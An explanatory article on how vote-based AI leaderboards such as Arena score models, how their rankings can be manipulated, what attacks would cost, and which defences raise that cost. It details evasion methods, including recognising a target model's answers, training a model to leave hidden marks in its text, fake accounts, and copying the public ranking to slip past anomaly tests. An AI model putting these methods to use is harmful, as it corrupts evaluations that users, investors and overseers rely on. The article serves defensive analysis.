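# How public AI benchmarks can be manipulated, and what makes manipulation costly

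## How benchmarks based on public votes work

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. The older kind gives every model the same fixed questions, and a program checks the answers against a key. This works well for arithmetic and multiple choice, but poorly for much of what people ask of a large language model (an AI system that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt). A letter of condolence, for example, has no single correct version. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give two more reasons why researchers turned to public voting. A small, static set of questions covers little of what users want, and the questions tend to leak into the text developers use to train models, so a high score may reflect memorized answers.

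Benchmarks can also rely on people to judge models. In an arena, a person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. The organiser (the body that runs the benchmark) combines the votes into a leaderboard, a published ranking of models by score. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started the best-known arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of such platforms is that people judge the models while using them for their own purposes. But because the platforms are open to the public, the organiser does not know most of the voters, and some of them may care which model wins.

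### One battle, from prompt to leaderboard

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt, which Arena's software sends to two randomly drawn models. Under Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models usually have equal chances of being drawn, with some adjustments. At least one model in each battle must be public, and at least a fifth of battles pair two public models. The other battles may include an unreleased model that its provider (the company or group that submits it) is testing under a code name before launch.

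The visitor sees the two answers without the models' names and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad (genai4a11, *Chatbot Arena*). The names are hidden until after the vote to keep brand loyalty from influencing the result. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names visible never counts towards the official ranking. The software draws a new pair of models after each vote, even within the same chat, so a visitor cannot keep voting on two models whose names have just appeared.

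Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from some direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in March, that turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. These votes come in the middle of a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding.

When calculating scores, Arena excludes battles in which an answer revealed the model's identity, and since September 2025 it has also excluded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena adds a newly released model to the leaderboard once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. If the votes come from a trial before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

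### From votes to points

A plain count of wins would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score per model. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718… Equal strengths give 50%. Only the gap between *a* and *b* affects the result: adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves all the probabilities as they were. An Arena score therefore has no meaning by itself, only in its distance from other scores.

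The strengths can't be observed directly, so the organiser's software estimates them by finding the set that would have made the recorded votes most probable. This procedure is called maximum likelihood estimation. For every ordered pair of models A and B, the software multiplies the number of times A beat B by the logarithm of P(A beats B), and it chooses the strengths that maximise the sum of these products. Because the software fits all the models together, a vote between two of them can slightly shift the scores of others. Arena also weights the battles to cancel out the effect of drawing some models more often than others.

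The published scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a gap in strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to points.

Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which would therefore be expected to win 42 of every hundred battles between them. The odds are 58 to 42, or about 1.38. The natural logarithm of 1.38 is about 0.323, and multiplying that by 173.7 gives a rating gap of about 56 points. Over the nineteen places from first to twentieth, the gap averages about three points per place.

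The top of Arena's Text leaderboard looked even tighter on 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the fifteenth model had 1,493, a 34-point gap that corresponds to the leader winning about 55% of battles between the two. The models in sixth to tenth place all had between 1,501 and 1,504 points, so five more points would have moved the tenth model up to sixth. Five more points raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 50.7%. In the same day's ranking for software and IT prompts, which was based on 3,086,586 votes, one point separated first place from second.

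Gaps this small are close to the smallest that can be detected from the votes. According to Hays and colleagues, a pair of models usually receives tens to hundreds of votes, and a single model receives thousands to tens of thousands. Calculated roughly, with the opponents' strengths treated as known, the 95% confidence interval for a model's score is about ±22 points with 1,000 votes and about ±7 points with 10,000.

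Arena acknowledges this by showing a raw rank and a rank spread beside each score. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given the confidence intervals of all the models. If every score on the November list had a confidence interval of plus or minus five points, the tenth model's rank spread would run from fifth to at least fifteenth.

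### Who takes part, and what each can influence

People enter a public benchmark in five roles, and each role comes with its own lever on the result.

| Role | Part in the benchmark | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Compares two answers and picks one | Which model gets the win |
| Prompt writer | Types the request that both models answer | The kind of task on which models meet |
| Question author | Writes items for a fixed set that every model must answer | The content of the test, and advance knowledge of it |
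| Provider | Submits models | Which models enter, how many, and when |
| Organiser | Runs the benchmark | Entry rules, the drawing of pairs, vote filters, the scoring method, and the choice of what to publish |

In Arena's text battles, the person who writes the prompt also votes on the responses. For video, members of a Discord community could once vote on clips that other people had requested, but in March 2026 Arena announced that only the person who wrote the prompt may vote. This rule makes sense because that person knows best what the request was for. But it also lets someone who wants to help a particular model choose a task that suits it and then vote for that model.

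Question authors matter in benchmarks whose organisers collect questions from the public and give the same set to every model, but they have no role in Arena's battles. The roles can also overlap. Arena is open to everyone, so a model provider's employees can vote too.

### Why a place on the list is worth having

In June 2026, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*, a post celebrating the company's revenue from paid evaluations. The Text leaderboard of 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Some newer rankings do not depend on voting alone. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists one for factual accuracy, added in July, and an Alignment Index, added in October, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions by AI agents.

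Many people act on the results. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, says that every major AI lab uses Arena, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits it with influence on funding, product launches and publicity. LMArena, under its earlier name, told its voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release, a claim that an organiser has an obvious interest in making. Hays and colleagues, outside researchers at MIT, similarly hold that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as a credible signal of quality, and that the incentive to improve one's standing grows with the importance of the ranking.

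Arena also uses the votes to build other products. Arena's *Multimodal Max* (2026) presents a router, a program that picks which model should handle a request, built using more than five million community votes. Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models, which are AI models that score answers in place of a human judge. It built these from millions of recorded preferences. False votes in this data could affect which models the router picks and how the reward models score answers, as well as the leaderboard.

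### Manipulation and its lookalikes

From here on, "manipulation" means deliberately changing a model's rank without a matching change in the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. The definition requires both intent and this mismatch because ranks also change for several innocent reasons.

Two equally good models will rarely finish with equal scores, because chance gives each one different opponents, prompts and voters. These random differences favour no model in advance, and their effect on scores shrinks as votes accumulate.

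Bias in sincere judgement is harder to deal with, because more votes do not remove it. In the battles that interrupt direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both effects by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry fit that estimate the size of each effect and keep it out of the models' scores. LMSYS (2024), the research group that published the leaderboard at the time, had earlier corrected for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists in the same way.

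Ranks also change when models really improve, and a provider may improve its model specifically to raise its rank. If a company studies the battles it lost, trains a model that handles those requests better, and climbs ten places, the ranking has worked as intended.

Some changes to a model are hard to classify as either exploiting voter bias or improving the model. For example, a provider might deliberately raise its model's rank by training it to write longer answers with more headings, purely because voters tend to like them. Whether the model's quality has also improved depends on what the benchmark's operators claim it measures. If they claim only that voters prefer these answers, the provider has earned the higher rank fairly. But Arena presents its Text leaderboard as showing which model is best at everyday chat, and by that standard the provider has exploited a flaw in the measurement.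 If a benchmark's operators never state what it measures, such disputes can't be settled.

Integrity is the degree to which a rank still reflects the claimed quality when someone tries to distort it. It differs from accuracy among honest participants, and the usual signs of accuracy don't indicate it. A confidence interval measures sampling error on the assumption that the votes are genuine. Ten thousand coordinated votes would narrow the interval just as ten thousand sincere votes would, but around the wrong score.

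There is little public evidence of how often this happens. Huang and colleagues printed a note in January 2025 in which the organisers of Chatbot Arena said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard through adversarial voting. The note is nearly two years old and predates most of the growth in the company's business. It is weak evidence even for its own period, because the votes in a careful campaign would look like everyone else's.

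## What it costs to manipulate a ranking

With so little evidence of real attempts, researchers have estimated what an attempt would cost. Huang and colleagues, a team that included Arena's own developers, published a formula for it in January 2025. Their attacker wants to move one model, the target, and has learned to recognise its answers even though Arena hides the names. The attacker votes whenever the target appears and skips every other battle. The bill is

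total cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + one-time cost of recognising the target

where N is the number of actions the attack takes and m is the number one account can perform before the organiser blocks it. An action is either a vote or an interaction, meaning any prompt the attacker sends, with or without a vote afterwards.

### What the organiser controls

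The length of an attack depends partly on how the organiser picks models for battles. Arena gives public models roughly equal chances of appearing, so most prompts bring up two models the attacker doesn't care about. An attack takes longer when more models are in rotation, so Arena's practice of retiring old models shortens it. Attacks are also shorter just after a model launches, when it tends to appear more often.

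The organiser sets m through rate limits and filters for odd voting patterns. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on what honest people do, for example by capping each account at the median user's number of queries. But that would also stop up to half of the honest users at some point, and the cap might be very low, because the 477,322 users in their data cast an average of only 3.5 votes each.

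The price of an account depends on what a voter must provide to get one. If Arena requires a login tied to an email address or phone number, an attacker has to obtain hundreds of them, while most honest visitors already have one. However, people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

Actions cost an attacker almost nothing unless the organiser makes them more expensive. The organiser can require a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for software) for each action, since the services that solve these for attackers charge per puzzle, or reject prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues treat the remaining cost, that of recognising the target, as roughly fixed and put it at $440.

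### A worked example

In a simulation using votes from 2024, Huang and colleagues raised an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first with 696 votes. Casting those votes took 45,000 interactions because the model appeared in only about one battle in 65. N should be 45,000 rather than 696 because every prompt uses up part of an account's allowance.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each account costs $1 and allows 100 actions. The attacker then needs 450 accounts, which cost $450. If the actions themselves are free, adding the $440 for recognition brings the total to $890.

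If every prompt must be new, the attacker has to build a new recognition program for each one. Huang and colleagues estimate that each program costs about $2.20, which pays for 50 answers from each of 30 models at the rates providers charged at the time. Their $440 is the same expense for 200 prompts, so adding it would count it twice. At $2.20 each, 45,000 programs cost $99,000. The accounts bring the total to $99,450, more than a hundred times the earlier figure.

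Most of that increase depends on which prompts the organiser compares. Huang and colleagues propose rejecting or down-weighting reused prompts when updating the leaderboard, and only votes affect the leaderboard. If the organiser compares only the prompts that led to votes, an attacker can send the same prompt until the target appears, vote once, and then switch to a new prompt. The attack then needs 696 new prompts instead of 45,000.

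| Rule on prompts | Accounts | New prompts | Recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse allowed | $450 | $0 | $440 | $890 |
| New prompt for every vote | $450 | $1,531 | Included in prompts | $1,981 |
| New prompt for every interaction | $450 | $99,000 | Included in prompts | $99,450 |

CAPTCHAs work the same way. At an assumed one cent each, they would cost the attacker an extra $450 if Arena required one for every prompt, but only $7 if it required one for every vote.

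These totals are not the cost of attacking Arena today. According to Huang and colleagues, the platform already had bot protection, rate limits and malicious-user detection, and was adding logins and a CAPTCHA service. By November 2026, Arena's Text leaderboard also had about 5.5 times as many votes as the 2024 simulation. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that the number of manipulated votes, prompts or entries an attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Scaling up in proportion gives a crude estimate of 3,900 votes and 250,000 interactions, or about $2,900 if prompts can be reused.

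Other attacks need fewer interactions. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who also votes in battles where the target model does not appear, and improved rankings with only hundreds of votes. This attacker wastes few prompts but has to recognise many models instead of one.

### When an attack pays

The formula covers only expenses. To decide whether an attack is worthwhile, an attacker also has to consider what the higher rank is worth and what happens if someone finds out. Let C be the total cost from the formula and V the value of reaching the desired rank. Let Δp be the amount by which the attack raises the probability of reaching it, q the chance of exposure, and L the loss that exposure would bring. An attacker who cares only about the average result breaks even when

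Δp × V = C + q × L

and profits when the left side is larger. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?*, a post by a company that sells bot detection, gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, which makes Δp 0.5. If exposure costs nothing, the $890 attack pays when the rank is worth more than $1,780, and the $99,450 attack pays only above $198,900.

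Detection can help in two ways. A filter that removes false votes before they affect the ranking lowers Δp, even if nobody learns who cast them. A penalty works only if someone can identify the attacker, but it can add far more to the expected cost of manipulation than the price of accounts does. If exposure would cost an AI company $10 million in lost business, a 1% chance of exposure adds $100,000 to that expected cost.

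### Providers, rivals and enthusiasts

A model's own provider can manipulate its ranking at the lowest cost. It can log everything the model writes and check Arena's answers against the log, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. Recognising the model's answers then takes almost no effort for any prompt, so a rule requiring new prompts is much less of an obstacle. The provider may also gain the most, because the ranking influences funding and publicity.

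A provider also risks its reputation, though Arena's published rules add little to that risk. Arena's leaderboard policy provides for removing a model if the released version differs from the one tested, or if the provider withdraws access within 30 days, but it sets no penalty for false votes. Fleisig and colleagues showed that providers can also raise a model's rank without false votes, by entering extra models or choosing favourable prompts.

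A rival may want to push a competitor down. In the 2024 simulation, moving the top model to second place took 557 votes and 35,000 interactions, somewhat fewer than moving the second model to first. But a rival can't consult the competitor's logs, and every other company on the list shares the benefit. It might do better to frame the competitor. If Arena removed any model that received suspicious votes, a rival could cast obviously false votes for the competitor's model. An organiser therefore needs evidence of who cast the votes before it punishes the model that gained from them.

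An enthusiast might manipulate a ranking to support a favourite company or simply to show that the attack works. They have little to lose except an account, so the threat of exposure is a weak deterrent. The cost can still deter them, because a determined hobbyist might spend $890 but is unlikely to spend $99,450.

### People who bet on the leaderboard

Prediction markets give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to care about its rank. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens. Two of the largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, use Arena's Text leaderboard to settle some contracts. According to the monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), which come from the two markets' own data, Polymarket's contracts on which company has the best model drew about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026.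 Monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and fell to $4.2 million by October 2026.

Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract terms, the market settles based on the ranking at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on a set date, and later revisions don't count. False votes therefore only need to go unnoticed until then.

The break-even condition also determines how large a bet the attacker needs. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1, and an attack raises the chance of winning from 20% to 70%. Each contract then earns an average profit of 50 cents, so the attacker needs 1,780 contracts to cover an $890 attack and 198,900 to cover a $99,450 attack. In October 2026 Kalshi's traders exchanged only about 97,000 contracts on the top model, so the more expensive attack could not have broken even there. Polymarket had much more trading, but volume overstates the possible profit because the same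 contract can change hands many times and a large purchase pushes up the price.

How far a ranking must be shifted to win a bet also depends on the bet's wording. On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate reported three Google models at the top of the leaderboard, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. Kalshi's contracts name a single model, so someone betting on the second-placed Gemini 4 Argon needed it to pass only one model, which was 11 points ahead. Polymarket's contracts name a company, so someone betting on Anthropic needed one of its models to pass all three of Google's.

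There is no documented case of a bettor manipulating Arena. According to Raab (2025), one trader made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5, but he did it by noticing that other people were misreading a ranking site.

The closest parallel comes from music. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by nearly 70% on 28 and 29 June 2026, taking it from fourth to first on Spotify's daily US chart. Kalshi's traders had given the song about a 2.5% chance of reaching number one that month. Spotify later removed some 500,000 streams as artificial, but Castle notes that Kalshi had already settled the bet on the uncorrected chart. Nobody has publicly shown that a bettor was responsible, and Complete Music Update's *Spotify zaps half a million streams* reports that Spotify expressed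 no opinion on the cause.

A bettor who is caught may not lose much. Kalshi bans people from trading on outcomes they can influence directly or indirectly. Read literally, this rule covers anyone who votes on Arena. Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) describes a political candidate who bet on his own candidacy, for which Kalshi made him pay $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years. A 50% chance of paying the same amount would add only about $1,100 to the expected cost of an attack. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, said that such trading may also break federal rules on manipulation and fraud, so a bettor could face more than the exchange's own penalty.

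Another contract on top-ranked models, listed in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, excludes the ranking organisation's employees and anyone with material information that is not public. That presumably rules out a provider's employee who has seen an unreleased model's private test scores.

Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) explains that US law also prohibits exchanges from listing contracts that are susceptible to manipulation. An exchange can make an attack less attractive without Arena's help. Castle recommends limiting the size of a market according to the estimated cost of manipulating it, and delaying settlement while the source is still checking for fraud. A smaller market reduces V, and a delay gives the organiser time to remove false votes, which reduces Δp.

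### Why the standard is cost

Huang and colleagues concede that stopping a well-resourced attacker is almost unfeasible, because the attacker could hire many real people. By a rough calculation, this would probably not be very expensive. If 450 people each made 100 one-minute interactions, they would work 750 hours, which would cost $11,250 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, plus the cost of recognising the target. Many of the usual defences against bots would do little, because each person would have a genuine account and could solve the CAPTCHAs.

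An organiser could keep out hired strangers by using a fixed panel of known judges, but Huang and colleagues point out that the results would then be less representative of how people use models in real life. As long as voting stays open to the public, an organiser can make manipulation expensive but can't prevent it.

Wages of $11,250 would not deter a company for which first place is worth millions, but the risk of exposure might. Each of the 450 people hired is a possible witness. If each had an independent 1% chance of revealing the scheme, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 99%, and exposure could cost a large company much more than the wages.

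This deterrent is weaker if the workers don't know they are helping to manipulate the ranking. A company could pay them to write prompts in a language its model handles unusually well and to vote honestly on the answers. There would be no false votes for the workers to confess to or for a filter to detect. To limit the damage, the organiser would have to control how much any one kind of prompt can affect the ranking.

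## Who may vote, and how false voters are caught

A limit on each account restrains an attacker only if the organiser can tell one person from another. Otherwise, an attacker who reaches the limit can open another account. Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one actor a Sybil attack. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that an open system cannot rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches for participants' identities.

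### Why an open website cannot count people

Douceur distinguishes entities, which are actual people or computers, from identities, which are the names they appear under. The organiser of a voting website sees only identities. To learn whether two identities belong to different people, the organiser can ask a trusted agency, test the identities directly, or rely on already accepted identities to vouch for them.

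A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a puzzle that takes up most of a computer's capacity. But an attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a thousand participants. And unless the organiser tests everyone at the same moment, an attacker can pass the test under one name, free up the computer and pass it again under another, without limit. Arena's visitors arrive at all hours, so a puzzle given to each visitor on arrival has this weakness.

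Vouching also fails. If a site accepts any newcomer that five members vouch for, five attackers who get in honestly can then vouch for as many invented people as they like.

That leaves the trusted agency, which must give each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure this, and that in practice someone has to check people manually or in person, which is expensive and slow for a large system. The agency must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

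Most websites instead rely on identities issued by other organizations, such as email addresses, social media accounts or phone numbers. This makes false identities harder to obtain, but the issuers generally let one person hold several. Douceur also warns that a website can lose this protection when an issuer changes its rules for unrelated reasons.

### Voting rules that make extra votes useless

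An organiser who can't keep false names out could instead try to choose an aggregation rule under which using them doesn't help a voter. Economists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting additional votes. They usually also require participation, which means that nobody gains by not voting, and neutrality, which means that the rule treats all the alternatives alike.

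Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified the rules that meet all three requirements, and votes barely affect their results. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks a winner at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or flips a coin between them if even one voter disagrees. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that when voters may hold any preferences, no rule that always gives a definite winner without using chance can meet all three requirements.

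With two alternatives, a vote of 100 to 1 therefore ends in a coin flip. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a way around this by dropping the assumption that extra votes are free. Let *c* be the price of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A leads B and both have at least one vote, the best rule is

P(A wins) = the smaller of 1 and ½ + *c* × (A's votes − B's votes)

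An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth more than it costs. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of 3 to 2 gives A a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 5 to 1 makes A certain to win. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*) votes. Such close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 100%.

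The size of the electorate needed depends on the price of a vote. Suppose first place is worth $1 million to a company and an extra vote costs 26 cents. Then *c* is 0.00000026, and the rule guarantees victory only to an alternative that leads by about 1.9 million votes. That is about a fifth of all votes on Arena's Text leaderboard in November 2026.

The rule also fails when supporters share the cost. In a two-all tie with *c* at 0.15, A's two supporters can each buy one extra vote. Together they raise A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer derived the best rule that withstands such groups, but this second rule often picks the less popular alternative. If *c* is 0.1 and A's support lies between a third and two thirds, it does so at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

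These theorems concern the choice of a single winner, whereas an arena ranks hundreds of models from pairwise votes. The difficulty is much the same, though, because Arena's Bradley-Terry fit responds to false votes as well as honest ones. An organiser who wants the ranking to keep responding to honest votes therefore has to make false voting difficult.

In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume that an organiser can influence how many identities each voter has but can't hold everyone to one. They propose a criterion for comparing methods that limit false names. The way identities are spread among voters matters as well as their number. Giving every voter exactly three accounts wouldn't change the winner of a two-way vote, but giving one voter 450 and everyone else one might.

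### The barriers and their prices

The 2024 simulation of an attack on Chatbot Arena required 45,000 interactions, or 450 accounts if each is limited to 100. At an assumed price of one dollar each, the accounts would cost $450. Market prices suggest that accounts often cost less than a dollar.

Requiring voters to log in is the lightest barrier. If an organiser accepts social media logins, an attacker can use whichever accepted platform has the cheapest accounts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), verifying a fake account costs a global average of $0.08 on Meta, $0.10 on X and Instagram, and $0.11 on LinkedIn. Verifying 450 accounts at $0.10 each would cost $45.

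Requiring a login also discourages honest people. According to the Community Data Science Collective's summary of *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020), 136 Fandom.com wikis received fewer poor contributions after they began requiring accounts, but good contributions fell by much more. Some of the loss came from members who already had accounts, apparently because newcomers' edits had been prompting them to contribute. The loss among existing members should be smaller in an arena, where voters don't respond to one another's votes.

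Losing honest voters also makes an attack easier, because it takes fewer false votes to shift a smaller dataset. If a login requirement halved the number of honest votes, an attacker would need only half as many false ones, so the requirement would have to double the cost of each false vote to keep the total cost of the attack the same.

Phone verification costs the attacker somewhat more. Sellers run banks of SIM cards and pass on the codes that platforms text to new users. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a price index for this market that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In that index, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

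An attacker can buy phone numbers wherever they are cheapest, so Japan's high price protects only a site that refuses numbers from other countries. The price of a working account also depends on how often verification succeeds. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the 21% rate, a working US account costs about $1.24 rather than $0.26 if the attacker also pays for failures. Many platforms now reject virtual numbers, whereas a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

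Phone checks exclude people who have no number of their own and deter those who don't want to give theirs to an AI website. An organiser could deter fewer people by asking for a number only when an account behaves suspiciously.

Rate limits raise the cost of an attack by forcing the attacker to use more accounts. Cutting each account's allowance from 100 interactions to 10 raises the number of accounts needed from 450 to 4,500, which at US phone prices costs $1,170 instead of $117. The lower limit would also inconvenience the site's most enthusiastic users. Arena encourages heavy use, saying in its FAQ that visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. An organiser could leave use unlimited and count only each account's first ten votes, but the attacker in the simulation cast 696 votes and would need only 70 accounts.

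CAPTCHAs raise the cost of an attack less than their inconvenience suggests. Solving services have long advertised rates of roughly one to three dollars per thousand puzzles, well below the one cent per puzzle assumed in the earlier example. At three dollars per thousand, requiring a puzzle for every prompt adds $135 to the cost of the attack, and requiring one for every vote adds about $2. If each puzzle took honest users ten seconds, solving one for each of the 9.2 million votes on the Text leaderboard would have taken more than 25,000 hours. Visual puzzles can also shut out people with poor eyesight.

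The strictest barrier is proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a human who has not registered before, ideally without revealing the person's name. One approach uses biometrics, such as the iris scans taken by the company World. Researchers have also proposed tests that are easy for a person to pass once but very hard to pass twice at the same time. Such tests would meet Douceur's condition on timing, but everyone would have to take them at the same time, which poorly suits a website that people visit whenever they have a question.

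Proof of personhood would make bans effective because a blocked person couldn't register again, whereas an attacker can replace a blocked phone account for 26 cents. The attacker would have to borrow other people's credentials, and markets for verified accounts already exist. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security firm DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop offering TikTok accounts labelled as real-name verified, which implies that they have passed China's national identity check. If people lent their credentials for an illustrative $20 each, 450 sets would cost $9,000. Proof of personhood would also turn away more honest voters than the other barriers, including people who lack the required document, live far from a scanner, or are unwilling to hand over biometric data in order to vote.

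| Barrier | Price to the attacker | Cost for 45,000 interactions | Honest people most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media login | About $0.10 per account | $45 | Casual visitors |
| US phone number | $0.26 per account | $117 | People unwilling to share a number |
| Japanese phone number only | $4.93 per account | $2,219 | Nearly everyone outside Japan |
| US phone number, 10 interactions each | $0.26 per account | $1,170 | Frequent users |
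| CAPTCHA for every prompt | About $0.003 per puzzle | $135 | Frequent users and people with poor eyesight |
| Proof of personhood | $20 per credential (assumed) | $9,000 | People without access or worried about privacy |

The account prices assume 100 interactions per account unless the table gives another limit. None of the measured prices would deter a large company. The barriers work best together, because a low rate limit forces an attacker to buy many accounts, so any increase in the price per account adds more to the total cost.

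### When the voter is a program

CAPTCHAs and attention checks rely on the assumption that people can do things programs can't. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) tested that assumption with an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. Attention checks catch people who click without reading, but a language model processes every question. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, at about five cents per completed survey.

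An arena battle is easier to fake than a survey, because the visitor only has to write a prompt, read two answers and choose one. If an agent could complete an interaction for five cents, 45,000 interactions would cost $2,250, a fifth of the estimated wages for hired people. The attacker would also no longer need 450 helpers to keep quiet, which may matter more than the saving.

Agents also make false accounts look more natural. The University of Cambridge researchers note that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to seem more human. They cite a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In an arena, an agent could give each account its own interests, language and hours of activity.

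Paying people to judge answers doesn't guarantee human judgement either. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from an online research platform, and 34% reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so the temptation may be smaller, but a rater paid by the task still earns more by working faster. Letting a model choose isn't manipulation if the rater doesn't intend to help a particular model, but it still shifts the ranking towards the preferences of whichever AI systems the raters use.

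A proof-of-personhood credential can establish that a real, unique person owns an account, but that person can still let an agent vote.

### Testing whether an account votes like other people

Barriers let some false voters through, so an organiser also has to look for them among the votes. Huang and colleagues designed a test based on the idea that honest users show broadly similar preferences.

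The organiser first uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to choose each model. For a particular account, the software then multiplies the probabilities of all its choices. The result, *L*, is the likelihood of that sequence of votes if the account is honest. The test uses

T = −2 ln *L*

so a higher T means a less likely sequence. T also grows with the number of votes, so the software needs a comparison. It simulates many honest users who cast the same number of votes, calculates T for each, and finds the proportion whose T is at least as high as the account's. This proportion is the p-value. Huang and colleagues flag an account if it is below 1%.

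An account that votes only when its target appears, and always for the target, quickly stands out, because honest users spread their votes across many models. A more careful attacker therefore also votes in other battles. The simplest way is to vote at random, but the test can detect that too.

In ten battles where 80% of honest voters would choose the stronger model, a typical honest user chooses it eight times, which gives a T of 10.0. A random voter chooses it about five times, which gives a T of 18.3. The test flags anyone who chooses the weaker model six or more times, because only about 0.6% of honest users would do so. It catches 38% of random voters after ten votes and 96% after forty.

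An account can cast only so many votes before the test flags it, and this limit works like *m* in the cost formula. The attacker can respond by using more accounts and casting fewer votes from each. With three votes in such battles, the test flags only accounts that chose the weaker model every time, which a random voter does once in eight. The average user in the data behind the 2024 simulation cast 3.5 votes, so a false account with three votes also has an ordinary vote count.

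The test also loses power when models are closely matched, as they are at the top of Arena's Text leaderboard. If honest voters are evenly split in every battle, all sequences of votes are equally likely, so none looks suspicious.

### Copying the public ranking

An attacker can defeat the test by using the organiser's leaderboard. When the target isn't in a battle, the attacker recognises the two models, looks up their ranks and votes for the higher one. In the ten-battle example, this gives a T of 4.5, the lowest possible. These votes take little extra work, because the attacker is already sending thousands of prompts while waiting for the target. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, an attacker who copied the public ranking easily avoided detection.

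One way to detect false voters is for the organiser to add random noise to the published ratings and keep the true ones private. Honest voters, who judge the answers, still vote according to the true strengths on average, while an attacker who copies the leaderboard reproduces its errors. For each account, the organiser divides the probability of its votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores. A high ratio suggests that the account has been copying the leaderboard.

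In the simulations, more noise made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. As a rough calculation, suppose model A truly beats model B 55% of the time, but the published scores imply that B wins 55%. If an attacker copies the published odds, the organiser needs about 230 votes on such pairs before the evidence favours copying by 100 to 1. The noise has to shift the gap between the models by about 70 points to reverse the odds like this, but only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on 22 November 2026. A five-point shift would disturb the ranking much less, but the organiser would then need around 44,000 votes from the same account.

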